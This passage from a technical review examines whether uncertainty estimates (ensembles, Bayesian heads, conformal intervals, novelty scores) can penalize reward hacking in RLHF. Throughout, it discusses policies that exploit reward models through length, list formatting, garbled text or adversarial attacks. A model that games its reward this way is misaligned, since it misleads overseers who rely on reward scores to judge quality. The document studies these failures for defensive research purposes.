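The proxy reward alone did better at smaller n, with peaks of 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%, so its low figures at n = 512 reflect overoptimization. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, where accuracy with the penalty ended 1.5 points below its peak.

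However, the combined score depends mostly on novelty. Yu and colleagues scale novelty and the proxy reward to a standard deviation of 1 and give novelty a weight of 0.8. A weight of 1 means selecting on novelty alone, so the proxy reward presumably has a weight of 0.2. This amounts to a penalty coefficient of k = 4, so a response needs four standard deviations more reward to offset one more standard deviation of novelty. Compared with selecting on novelty alone, including the proxy reward raised accuracy by 0.8 points on GSM8K but made selection worse on the other two datasets.

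### The 22.1% on BigBench-Hard

The BigBench-Hard result seems odd at first, because the novelty score comes from a network trained on answers to school mathematics problems, yet it selected correct answers to quite different questions 13 times as often as the reward model did. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model follows misleading patterns on such hard questions, while the novelty score favors familiar patterns. They may be right, but the format of the answers is a more specific explanation.

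The paper's GSM8K prompt requires the model to end with its final answer after a row of hash signs. One long answer about laundry reached 50 pounds instead of 100 and left out the required last line. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000 answers, and the combined score ranked it 996th. A short, correct answer about rodents in a pet shop, which ended with the required line, rose from 976th to first. The two answers differ in both format and correctness, so the example does not show which difference affected the combined score.

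Other evidence suggests that answer format affected the scores. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and that selecting on novelty at least filters those out. This would raise measured accuracy if the grader rejects correct answers in the wrong format. The 1.7% accuracy is also much lower than guessing would achieve, since many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple choice. The reward model was therefore probably selecting answers that the grader could not read, as well as wrong ones.

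A reward model that ignores the required format is flawed. But if format explains the gain, the 22.1% is weak evidence that the novelty score detects errors in the proxy reward, because a simple program that checks for the final line might do as well. Another simple alternative is to take the most common final answer, since selecting the least novel of 512 responses is similar to selecting the most typical one. Yu and colleagues compared their method with three other ways of sampling or selecting answers, but not with either of these. If format does explain the gain, a wrong answer in the right format, such as 17 × 24 = 418 after the hash signs, would receive little or no penalty.

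### What the second network has to learn

The penalty helped much less when Yu and colleagues trained P to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.8, it rose to 74.9% using random features and 81.0% using the reward model's. The estimate therefore depends on what the reward model has learned to represent. Deeper layers also worked better, with accuracy rising from 77% for the second layer to 84% for the tenth, though this test had only 100 questions.

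The networks that reproduced T best gave the worst penalties. Simplified versions of P had reconstruction losses of 0.24–0.28 and led to accuracies of 81.3–82.2% at the largest n. Versions with the same structure as the reward model reduced the loss to 0.127, but accuracy fell to 78.4–80.2%. Yu and colleagues infer that these versions also reproduce T on unfamiliar text, which removes the signal. A perfect copy of the reward model's first ten layers would have zero error on all text. A developer therefore can't choose P by its training loss and has to test the penalty itself on examples where the true reward is known.

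Their theory covers a much simpler case. It assumes that the familiar embeddings lie in a subspace V, that the true reward depends only on V, and that the proxy reward is exactly right within V but also depends on other directions. If P and T are linear, training never changes how P treats directions outside V. The error is then roughly proportional to the length of the part of the embedding outside V, and a large enough k cancels the proxy reward's mistakes.

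By assumption, then, every mistake lies in an unfamiliar direction, so the theorem cannot help to decide whether novelty and error go together. It also does not reproduce overoptimization. Under these assumptions, unpenalized best-of-n still obtains a fixed fraction of the best possible true reward,

1/√(1 + ρ²),

where ρ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward's mistakes divided by that of the true reward. If the two are equal, the fraction is 71%, and the true reward keeps rising with n, as it does with the independent noise that Gao and colleagues analysed. On GSM8K, by contrast, accuracy fell. Finally, the theorem requires the training responses for P to stay inside V while the candidates leave it. In the experiments, the same policy wrote both, so the candidates with large errors were unusual for that policy but not necessarily for the reward model.

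### Feature collapse

Like the estimates from the last layer, a distance cannot separate responses that have the same embedding. A network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a Gaussian process then assigns high confidence to its predictions on the unfamiliar inputs.

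This happens because training a network to predict labels doesn't reward it for preserving differences that don't affect those labels. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), discarding information can even improve performance on the training distribution, when the network can rely on a misleading correlation instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance gave a dog a higher score than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%.

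A similar failure occurs in robotics. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model to predict what a simulated car would see next, using data in which the car never entered one particular obstacle. When the car headed into that obstacle, the model predicted that it would reappear somewhere safe. A distance computed from that predicted state would not have signaled anything unusual.

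Preserving more information can also make detection worse. Li and colleagues found that many directions in an embedding add noise to the Mahalanobis distance without helping to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Keeping only the most useful directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so there was no way to choose them in advance.

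Reward models face the same trade-off. InfoRM compresses heavily, since its loss penalizes all information in the embedding. Repetition and needless refusals affect which answer annotators prefer, so training favors keeping information about them, which may be why those failures stand out so clearly. But if annotators rarely noticed an arithmetic error, the loss does little to make the embedding distinguish 418 from 408.

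*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests for collapse by comparing how densely familiar embeddings surround familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two ranges of density do not overlap, none of the unfamiliar inputs tested has collapsed onto a familiar one. In the paper's experiments, regularizing the feature space during training removed the overlap. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way to reduce collapse in classifiers without retraining them.

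The density test needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, but before optimization a developer has few examples of the exploits that a policy will find. Optimization against a distance penalty may also favour exploits whose features collapse onto those of familiar responses, since these escape the penalty.

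## How good the estimates are on ordinary comparisons

Before optimization, a developer has thousands of ordinary comparisons but few exploits to test an uncertainty estimate on. Researchers use the comparisons to check whether a reward model's probabilities match annotators' choices and whether its uncertainty is higher where it is wrong. A good result on either check is weaker evidence for an uncertainty penalty than it may seem.

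### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators prefer that response 70% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/n)·|f_b − p_b|,

where bin b holds n_b of the n comparisons, p_b is their average predicted probability, and f_b is the share in which annotators preferred the response. Suppose a model predicts 90% for 100 comparisons and is right on 80 of them, and predicts 60% for 300 and is right on 180. Only the 90% bin is off, by 0.10, and it holds a quarter of the comparisons, so the ECE is 0.025. Each comparison has to enter the calculation in both orders. If the preferred response always came first, f_b would be 100% in every bin.

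A low ECE does not make a model useful, since a model that gives every comparison 50% has an ECE of zero. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors can also cancel in calibration measures that pool unlike cases. Suppose a model gives the longer answer a 70% chance of winning in both chat and mathematics. If the longer answer wins 90% of the chat comparisons and 50% of an equal number of mathematics comparisons, the ECE is zero, but a policy could still exploit the model's preference for length in mathematics.

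Thies and colleagues also measured the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small mistake there makes a response wrong. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, additional training cut a 32-billion-parameter model's ECE on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2% and raised its accuracy from 81% to 91%.

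The ECE depends only on the proxy reward r̂, so it does not test the uncertainty estimate u. *RewardUQ* extends it to intervals of the form r̂ ± βu, where β is a chosen multiplier. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) counts only violations of the upper limit that these intervals put on the probability that y beats y′:

EBCE = Σ (n_b/n)·max(f_b − h_b, 0),

where h_b is the average upper limit in the bin. If h_b is 70% and annotators prefer the response 75% of the time, the bin contributes 0.05 times its share of the comparisons.

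An uninformative u can pass this test. If u is huge for every response, no limit is violated and the EBCE is zero. If u is zero for every response, the EBCE is half the ECE, because an overestimate for a pair of responses in one order is an underestimate in the other. A well-calibrated reward model therefore gets a low EBCE even without an uncertainty estimate.

### Confident or unconfident, right or wrong

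*RewardUQ* also tests whether uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones. A prediction is right if the preferred response has the higher score, and confident if the two responses' score intervals do not overlap. With a good estimate, many right predictions are confident and few wrong ones are. Like other ways of combining score intervals, the overlap rule can overstate uncertainty when the two scores share an offset.

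To rank models, *RewardUQ* combines the outcomes into one score,

C_right / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C_wrong / ((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is the accuracy, and C_right and C_wrong are the shares of all comparisons that are confident and right, and confident and wrong.

A model with 80% accuracy that is confident on 90% of its right predictions and half of its wrong ones scores 0.58. With u set to zero, every prediction is confident and the score falls to 0.40, so useful uncertainty estimates do raise the score. But a model with 90% accuracy and u set to zero scores 0.62. A model can therefore rank higher because of better rewards rather than better uncertainty estimates.

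### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear head, and dropout. The dropout method starts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is a multiple of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dropout sets random entries of the policy's last embedding to zero, and u is the standard deviation of the reward over 20 such random choices. This u probably does not measure a lack of data, because duplicating every comparison in the training set would leave the best-fitting weights and u unchanged, while the Bayesian head's u would shrink.

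The underlying models were Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already tuned for reward modelling. The study trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). It chose the settings on UltraFeedback and tested the methods on RewardBench.

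The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for these two types of head, which rely on a frozen embedding. On general Qwen3 models, dropout and adapter ensembles both outperformed them. Starting from Skywork raised accuracy as well as the share of predictions that were both confident and correct, so the improvement was not only in the uncertainty estimates.

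The ranking is harder to interpret because the multiplier β was 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A smaller multiplier narrows the intervals, so more predictions count as confident, whether right or wrong. A developer who subtracts k·u chooses k separately, so the important property of u is how it varies between responses. A single cutoff between confident and unconfident predictions captures only part of that variation.

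Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As size increased, the share of confident, wrong predictions fell more slowly than the share of confident, right ones rose. Calibration was less uniform, though *RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04 across all configurations. The smallest Qwen3 model kept most of its probabilities near 50% but was slightly overconfident in the rest. EBCE rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

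The study leaves out policy training because reinforcement learning results depend on much besides the uncertainty estimate. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means the study cannot show which method would best prevent overoptimization.

### Calibrated predictions with poor uncertainty estimates

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) had already found that a calibrated ensemble can give poor uncertainty estimates. They trained reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries, most of them summaries of Reddit posts. Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained language model with its own random last layer, and training updated all its parameters. They used a form of bootstrapping that randomly weighted each comparison 0 or 2 for each member, so each member learned from about half the data.

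The first experiment tested active learning, which uses uncertainty to choose which comparisons annotators should label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested a label for the one the ensemble members disagreed on most, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50% did not help either.

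To test the estimates directly, the researchers needed to know the true probability of each label. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew labels from them to train new ensembles. They then compared each ensemble's disagreement about a comparison with its error, measured as the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. At that peak, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

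Yet the ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated. Irving explained in the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (AXRP, 2022) that calibration concerns total uncertainty. The ensemble got the total right but failed to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric part was large and varied widely between comparisons, and the reward models agreed with annotators on only 61–65% of the Reddit test comparisons.

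Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that shared pretraining limits diversity. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra. Suppose each of J members has an error c + v_j, where c is common to all of them and the v_j are independent with equal variance. Then

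variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(v)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J)·Var(v).

The common error c does not affect how much the members disagree, so no calculation using only their scores can detect it. In one test, averaging four evaluators reduced the error variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. The 1.5 figure may be too low, because the test measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose mistakes look like an error common to all four.

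Since 2022, developers have gained larger starting models already tuned for reward modelling and training terms that keep ensemble members different from one another. Later researchers have also reached high performance with far fewer labels by using uncertainty to choose the comparisons, so the negative result on active learning has held up less well than the weak correlation. But *RewardUQ* does not report the correlation between u and error, so it does not show whether newer estimates do better on the measure most relevant to a penalty.

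### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses data held out from training to adjust the width of a model's intervals so that they contain the true value at a chosen rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a reward model that predicts quantiles of a response's rating, in a method called UARM. The median is the proxy reward, and each gap between neighbouring quantiles is equally likely to contain the rating.

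Suppose the predicted quantiles form 20 gaps, each meant to contain the rating 5% of the time. For each held-out response, UARM finds the smallest number m such that the narrowest run of m consecutive gaps contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out responses and a coverage target of 90%, it takes the 900th smallest of these numbers, m̂. The interval for a new response is its narrowest run of m̂ gaps, and the interval's width is the uncertainty estimate. If the predicted quantiles were exact, m̂ would be about 18, but if they are too close together, m̂ is larger and every interval widens.

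The 90% guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 999 held-out responses and the new one is equally likely. Random draws from the same source satisfy this. The new response's m is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks (ignoring ties), so it is among the lowest 900 with probability 90%, however bad the reward model is.

The 90% guarantee is an average over responses, so intervals can meet it by always containing the rating for a familiar 80% of responses and containing it only half the time for the other 20%. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also approaches 90% for individual responses, assuming that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. The intervals cover individual ratings rather than the average rating, so disagreement among raters widens them. The conformal step picks one m̂ for all responses and cannot separate this disagreement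 from missing data.

Their experiments rank test responses by uncertainty and measure the squared error on the least uncertain half. The table compares UARM with an ensemble and with the best of the other methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Ensemble | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
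| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, though its lead was small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The methods also differ in their reward predictions, so a method with lower error may not be better at ranking responses by uncertainty. A method can also reduce its error by selecting responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. The reported figures imply that UltraFeedback ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in a random half but only 1.9 in the half that UARM selected.

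### Reweighting the training signal

UARM does not subtract its uncertainty from the reward. It changes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. UARM uses

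A_i = [s²/(s² + v_i)]·(r̂_i − r̄)/s,

where v_i is a noise variance calculated from the width of the response's interval, r̄ is the group's average reward, and s² is the group's variance minus the average v_i. A wide interval shrinks the advantage towards zero. (The formula for v_i divides the full width of the interval by a normal quantile, where half the width would be correct. This makes v_i four times too large under the method's own assumption of normal noise.)

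Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt asking for a brief tip. A verbose response full of buzzwords gets a reward of 20, a good response gets 8, and the group average is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the two responses advantages of +1.66 and −0.15. If the verbose response has a wide interval, UARM reduces its advantage to nearly zero. But the inflated reward still raises the group average, so the good response still has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that multiplying an advantage by a positive weight cannot change its sign.

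Pan and colleagues report tests of UARM only on fixed datasets, although their abstract says it reduces reward hacking. Lee and colleagues used it to train a policy on labelled mathematics problems and unlabelled questions from other subjects. That policy averaged 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks and 50.0% on others, compared with 42.7% and 56.6% for one trained with their own method, which compares intervals in pairs. The two methods also took their rewards from different models, so the weighting is only one possible reason for the gap.

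### Why optimization breaks the guarantee

Policy training breaks exchangeability because the held-out responses come from one source and the new responses come from a policy that has learned to score well. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this as feedback covariate shift, in which the test data depend on the training data. Best-of-n also breaks exchangeability, even though the policy's weights stay the same, because the highest-scoring response is not a random draw. An interval that fails for one response in 1,000 fails for about 12 of 12,500 candidates, and selection favours those whose proxy reward is too high.

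Calibration can change even without optimization. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. The models overestimated this chance, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder.

One remedy is to give more weight to held-out responses that resemble the current policy's. The correct weight is the ratio of a response's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. Lee and colleagues estimate this ratio from a few features that a language model assigns to each response. If the new response's weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% interval expands to cover the whole reward scale, so the interval for a very unfamiliar response is valid but uninformative.

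Their correction assumes that responses with the same features have the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. Exploits violate this assumption. If a policy learns to write worse answers with the same features, the weights do not change and the intervals remain too narrow. In a synthetic task with a 90% target, the corrected intervals contained the true reward 92.6–94.4% of the time, averaged over training. All the methods in that test used the correction, so the test does not show how far coverage would have fallen without it. Coverage averaged over all responses can also look good when the intervals fail on the few responses with the highest scores.

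### How rarely a test sample contains an exploit

Suppose one response in 10,000 is an exploit whose u is too small. A test on 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, so there is an 82% chance that it includes no such exploit. If one does appear, it barely affects an average over 1,000 comparisons. But there is a 71% chance that 12,500 draws for a single prompt include at least one, and best-of-n selects it if its penalized score is the highest.

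A poor result on ordinary comparisons does not rule out an estimate either, because one that hardly distinguishes good predictions from bad ones on normal summaries could still rise sharply on the "quality and quality" loop. Tests on ordinary comparisons can reveal overconfidence and unsuitable embeddings, but choosing an estimate for a penalty also requires measuring u on responses produced by optimization.

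## Whether uncertainty rises on responses that exploit the reward model

An uncertainty penalty has to lower the scores of bad responses more than the scores of the good responses they compete with. Both are responses to the same prompt with high proxy rewards, because optimization drops the others. Within that group, the uncertainty estimate u has to be larger where the proxy reward r̂ is further above the true reward r* (the tracking property). Most tests on optimized responses check a weaker property, and the few that come close to checking this one give mixed results.

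### What the penalty needs from u

Let ε = r̂ − r* be the error in the proxy reward. The penalized score is

r̂ − k·u = r* + (ε − k·u),

so it ranks responses correctly if k·u matches ε up to a constant. An imperfect match still helps. If u and ε have a correlation of ρ across the candidates, the best k leaves errors with a variance of (1 − ρ²)·Var(ε). With ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the errors falls by 56%. With ρ = 0.36, the highest correlation that Gleave and Irving found between disagreement and error on ordinary comparisons, it falls by only 7%.

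An uncertainty estimate doesn't give the direction of the reward model's error, so by itself it cannot separate overrated responses from underrated ones. But responses with a high proxy reward r̂ tend to be overrated, and more so when uncertainty is high. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation u. A response with r̂ = 3 is then overrated by 3u²/(1 + u²) on average, which is 0.6 points for u = 0.5 and 2.4 points for u = 2. A response with r̂ = −3 is underrated by the same amounts on average. Across all responses, u is uncorrelated with the signed error, although it predicts that error well among high-scoring responses.

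A rise in average uncertainty during training does not establish the tracking property. Suppose a policy writes two responses to a prompt early in training, with errors of 0 and 2 and uncertainties of 1.1 and 0.9. Late in training it writes two more, with errors of 4 and 6 and uncertainties of 3.1 and 2.9. Over all four responses, uncertainty and error have a correlation of 0.85. But at each stage the more overrated response has the lower uncertainty, so it receives the smaller penalty.

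High uncertainty on unfamiliar text is also weak evidence that uncertainty rises on responses that exploit the reward model. Sun and colleagues tested PURM on legal questions and Japanese text, but a policy answering an English chat prompt rarely chooses between an English response and a Japanese one.

Some methods assume a version of the tracking property. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble and between annotators, and assumes that some function of this uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. Under this assumption a low u guarantees a small error, so a single serious exploit with a low u would disprove the assumption.

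### Uncertainty and error over a training run

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their last-layer width rises with the error during policy training. They used two datasets, the HH-RLHF dialogues and a set of Reddit posts with summaries. For each dataset, they trained a 13-billion-parameter gold model, sampled preference labels from its probabilities, flipped 30% of the labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps of PPO, with no KL penalty so that overoptimization would be severe.

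Every 10 steps, the researchers logged the policy's responses and computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and three uncertainty estimates: the width, the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models, and the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models whose total size roughly matched that of the single proxy.

On both datasets, the width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. Disagreement within the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less closely, and on the Reddit summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Five such models did no better than three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had learned the preferences poorly. Another possible reason is that the policy was exploiting the 7-billion-parameter proxy. The gap would then consist of that model's mistakes, which smaller models need not disagree about.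 Zhang and colleagues claim no advantage for the width over the ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models, which takes far more computation.

These results may describe whole training steps rather than single responses. Zhang and colleagues plot uncertainty against the gap, but they don't give a correlation coefficient or say what each point represents. They write of lines and trends, which suggests that each point is an average over the responses at one step. If so, anything that drifts during training would also correlate with the gap. Summary length probably would, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that it doubled during their policy training on Reddit posts. The number of training steps would too, but it is useless as a penalty because it is the same for every response in a batch.

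On the Reddit summaries, the width stayed low between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards stayed close together. It was therefore more informative than a step counter, which would have risen regardless. The uncertainty from a Gaussian process fitted to the same embeddings rose considerably over those steps. The width is a plausible warning sign for a whole training run, but a penalty on single responses needs more than that.

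The gap also depends on the scales of the two scores. With 30% of the labels flipped, a proxy that fitted them perfectly would separate two responses by at most log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, however far apart their gold rewards were. This compression may account for part of any raw difference between the two scores.

### Tests on single responses

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared uncertainty with quality one response at a time. They trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and used the difference between the two proxies' scores as u. The correlation between u and the gold reward was −0.05 on responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to attack the first proxy. The first proxy gave similar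 scores to both sets, so differences in proxy reward do not explain the contrast.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful when it is high and adds noise when it is low. But the correlation of −0.05 covers ordinary responses at every level of proxy reward. In the example with normal errors, this correlation is zero even though u predicts the error among high-scoring responses. A near-zero correlation over all responses therefore does not rule out the tracking property.

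The correlation of −0.70 partly results from the method. Training rewarded the attacking policy for a high score from the first proxy and, with 8 to 12 times the weight, for a low score from the second, so a large u in the resulting responses mostly reflects a low score from the second proxy. The correlation is good evidence that the second proxy can identify these responses as bad, but not evidence about exploits that fool both proxies, which the policy was trained to avoid. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

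One of their ablations comes closer to testing disagreement itself. They counted an attack as a success if the first proxy scored the response above average for its prompt and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. When they weighted the two proxies equally, so that the policy sought only disagreement, it succeeded 16% of the time. Most of the responses found this way were not terrible by the gold model's standard, so two reward models can disagree strongly about how good a decent response is.

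Ordinary overoptimization also produced different responses than the adversarial search did. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the first proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Fewer than 3% of its attacks met the same criterion, and many of its responses were good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting. The −0.70 figure may not hold for such exploits.

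*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) has a better design for testing whether uncertainty rises on exploits. It compares 500 genuinely good responses with 500 exploits, all with proxy rewards above 0.85.

| Average score | Good responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, judging the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Detector using the reward model's representations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

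The result suggests that these exploits leave traces in the reward model's representations, which a lightweight estimate might detect. It does not show that any u would separate the two groups, because the detector was trained to find exploits, while an uncertainty estimate uses only the preference data. Computing the last-layer width, a distance and an adapter ensemble's disagreement on the same 1,000 responses would test this directly.

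Selecting answers to problems with known solutions is a less direct test, but it does compare responses to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing by the evaluators' average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and adding an uncertainty penalty raised this to 13. The test is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but if u had followed the error closely, the penalty should have led to correct choices on more of the 44. On similar problems, Yu and colleagues saw a larger gain from penalizing novelty, though the format of the answers may explain it.

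### Exploits that every ensemble member rewards

Disagreement can rise during training and still miss particular exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues found both in the same set of experiments. At intervals during policy training, they sampled five summaries of each Reddit post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty and between models with separate pretraining. (It would also fall if the five summaries became more alike, because there would be less difference in quality to agree on.)

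Their best-of-n results indicate how much of the overrating an ensemble can detect. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and n = 64, the model that selected the summaries scored them 2.21 points above the average for random ones. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models with the same pretraining as the selecting model, and 1.68 when measured by models with separate pretraining. So about a quarter of the apparent gain came from errors that separately pretrained models did not share. The 1.68 still includes any error common to all the models.

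Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such shared errors by training policies against an ensemble of five separately pretrained models and against each member alone. They identified five ways the trained policies moved far from their starting point.

| Task | Shift in the policy's responses | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | More answers in list form | From about 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
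| Reddit summaries | Longer summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | More copying from the post | Longest copied passage doubled |
| News summaries, rewarded for factual consistency | Shorter summaries | Rapid fall in length |
| News summaries, rewarded for factual consistency | Fewer summaries containing numbers | Rapid fall |

The policies trained on single members mostly moved in the same direction as the one trained on the ensemble, so the members evidently shared the preference, though only three of the five raised the share of list answers to about 50%. These policies also trained on the ensemble's average score, so the experiment did not measure disagreement on the responses themselves. A shift in style does not prove that quality fell, since a list can be a good answer, but summaries that keep getting shorter and dropping numbers probably lose information that readers want.

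The more recent *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics using evaluators from four model families, with a reward based on how likely each evaluator was to answer "Yes" when judging the solution. Accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the average reward kept rising. Using different model families therefore does not prevent overoptimization of an average. The four evaluators may not all have rewarded the same exploits, though, since a higher score from one evaluator can raise the average.

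Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared exploits by noting that ensemble members tend to differ most near the decision boundary, where either response could be preferred. Far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate a learned trend in the same direction, so their disagreement understates the error. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout and other estimates that do not depend on distance from the data to have the same problem.

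### Which exploits an estimate can catch

Whether the uncertainty estimate u rises on an exploit depends on what the preference data contain about it. The clearest success for an ensemble comes from a case with almost no relevant data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used a small simulated world with two rooms, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The agent that gathered the training data rarely went outside, so the labels hardly constrained the reward there. Single reward networks gave some outside locations very high rewards by accident. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent trained on the averaged reward did at least as well as the agent that gathered the data.

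Those networks received each location as a separate input that shared no features with the others, so they had little reason to make the same mistake at unfamiliar locations. Language reward models represent new text with features they learned from familiar text, so their errors have more in common.

A small model can separate three situations. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, which measure length, formality of tone and garbled text, and the training data contain 10,000 pairs:

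- In every pair one answer is longer, so the length coordinates are 0.5 and −0.5. Annotators choose the longer answer 75% of the time.
- Both answers in a pair have the same tone, which is formal (3) in half the pairs and casual (−3) in the other half, whatever their lengths.
- No answer contains garbled text, so that coordinate is always 0.

In this example, λ, the comparison weights w in H, and the multiplier b in the width all equal 1. The table gives the uncertainty for three responses, each three units from zero on one coordinate.

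| Estimate | Garbled text (0,0,3) | Extra length (3,0,0) | Formal tone (0,3,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head, using H | 3 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Ensemble of linear heads with random starting weights | 3 | near 0 | 3 |
| Width of Zhang and colleagues, using M | 3 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Mahalanobis distance | unbounded | 6 | 1 |

A typical training response has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.4.

All four estimates are high for garbled text, so a penalty is most likely to catch this exploit. Miao and colleagues' finding that hacked responses were outliers in InfoRM's embedding fits this case, since their labels mostly covered repetition and text that strayed from the question. Bukharin and colleagues found that one 70-billion-parameter reward model rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and that a 27-billion-parameter one rewarded answers that only repeated the prompt. These attacks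 transferred weakly or not at all to other reward models, which suggests that an ensemble of different models would disagree about them. But the search had selected responses that a second model scored low, which partly explains the poor transfer.

None of these estimates can rise, however, if feature collapse gives nonsense the same embedding as ordinary text.

**Extra length.** The data support the reward model's preference for length within the range that annotators saw, and the error comes from extending it too far. The best-fitting weight on length is log 3, or 1.1 points per unit, so the long response gains 3.3 points. The Bayesian linear head gives that response an uncertainty of only 0.03. The penalty weight k would have to be about 110 to cancel the gain, and the formal response would then lose 330 points.

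More comparisons make this worse. If the response is ℓ units longer than average and the weight on length is v with standard error s, the penalized bonus is

v·ℓ − k·s·ℓ = (v − k·s)·ℓ.

Both terms grow in proportion to ℓ, so the penalty stays smaller than the bonus however long the answers get. Because s shrinks as comparisons accumulate, the k needed to cancel the bonus grows roughly as the square root of the number of comparisons. The uncertainty measures how well the data determine the slope and doesn't account for the possibility that the true reward stops following a straight line.

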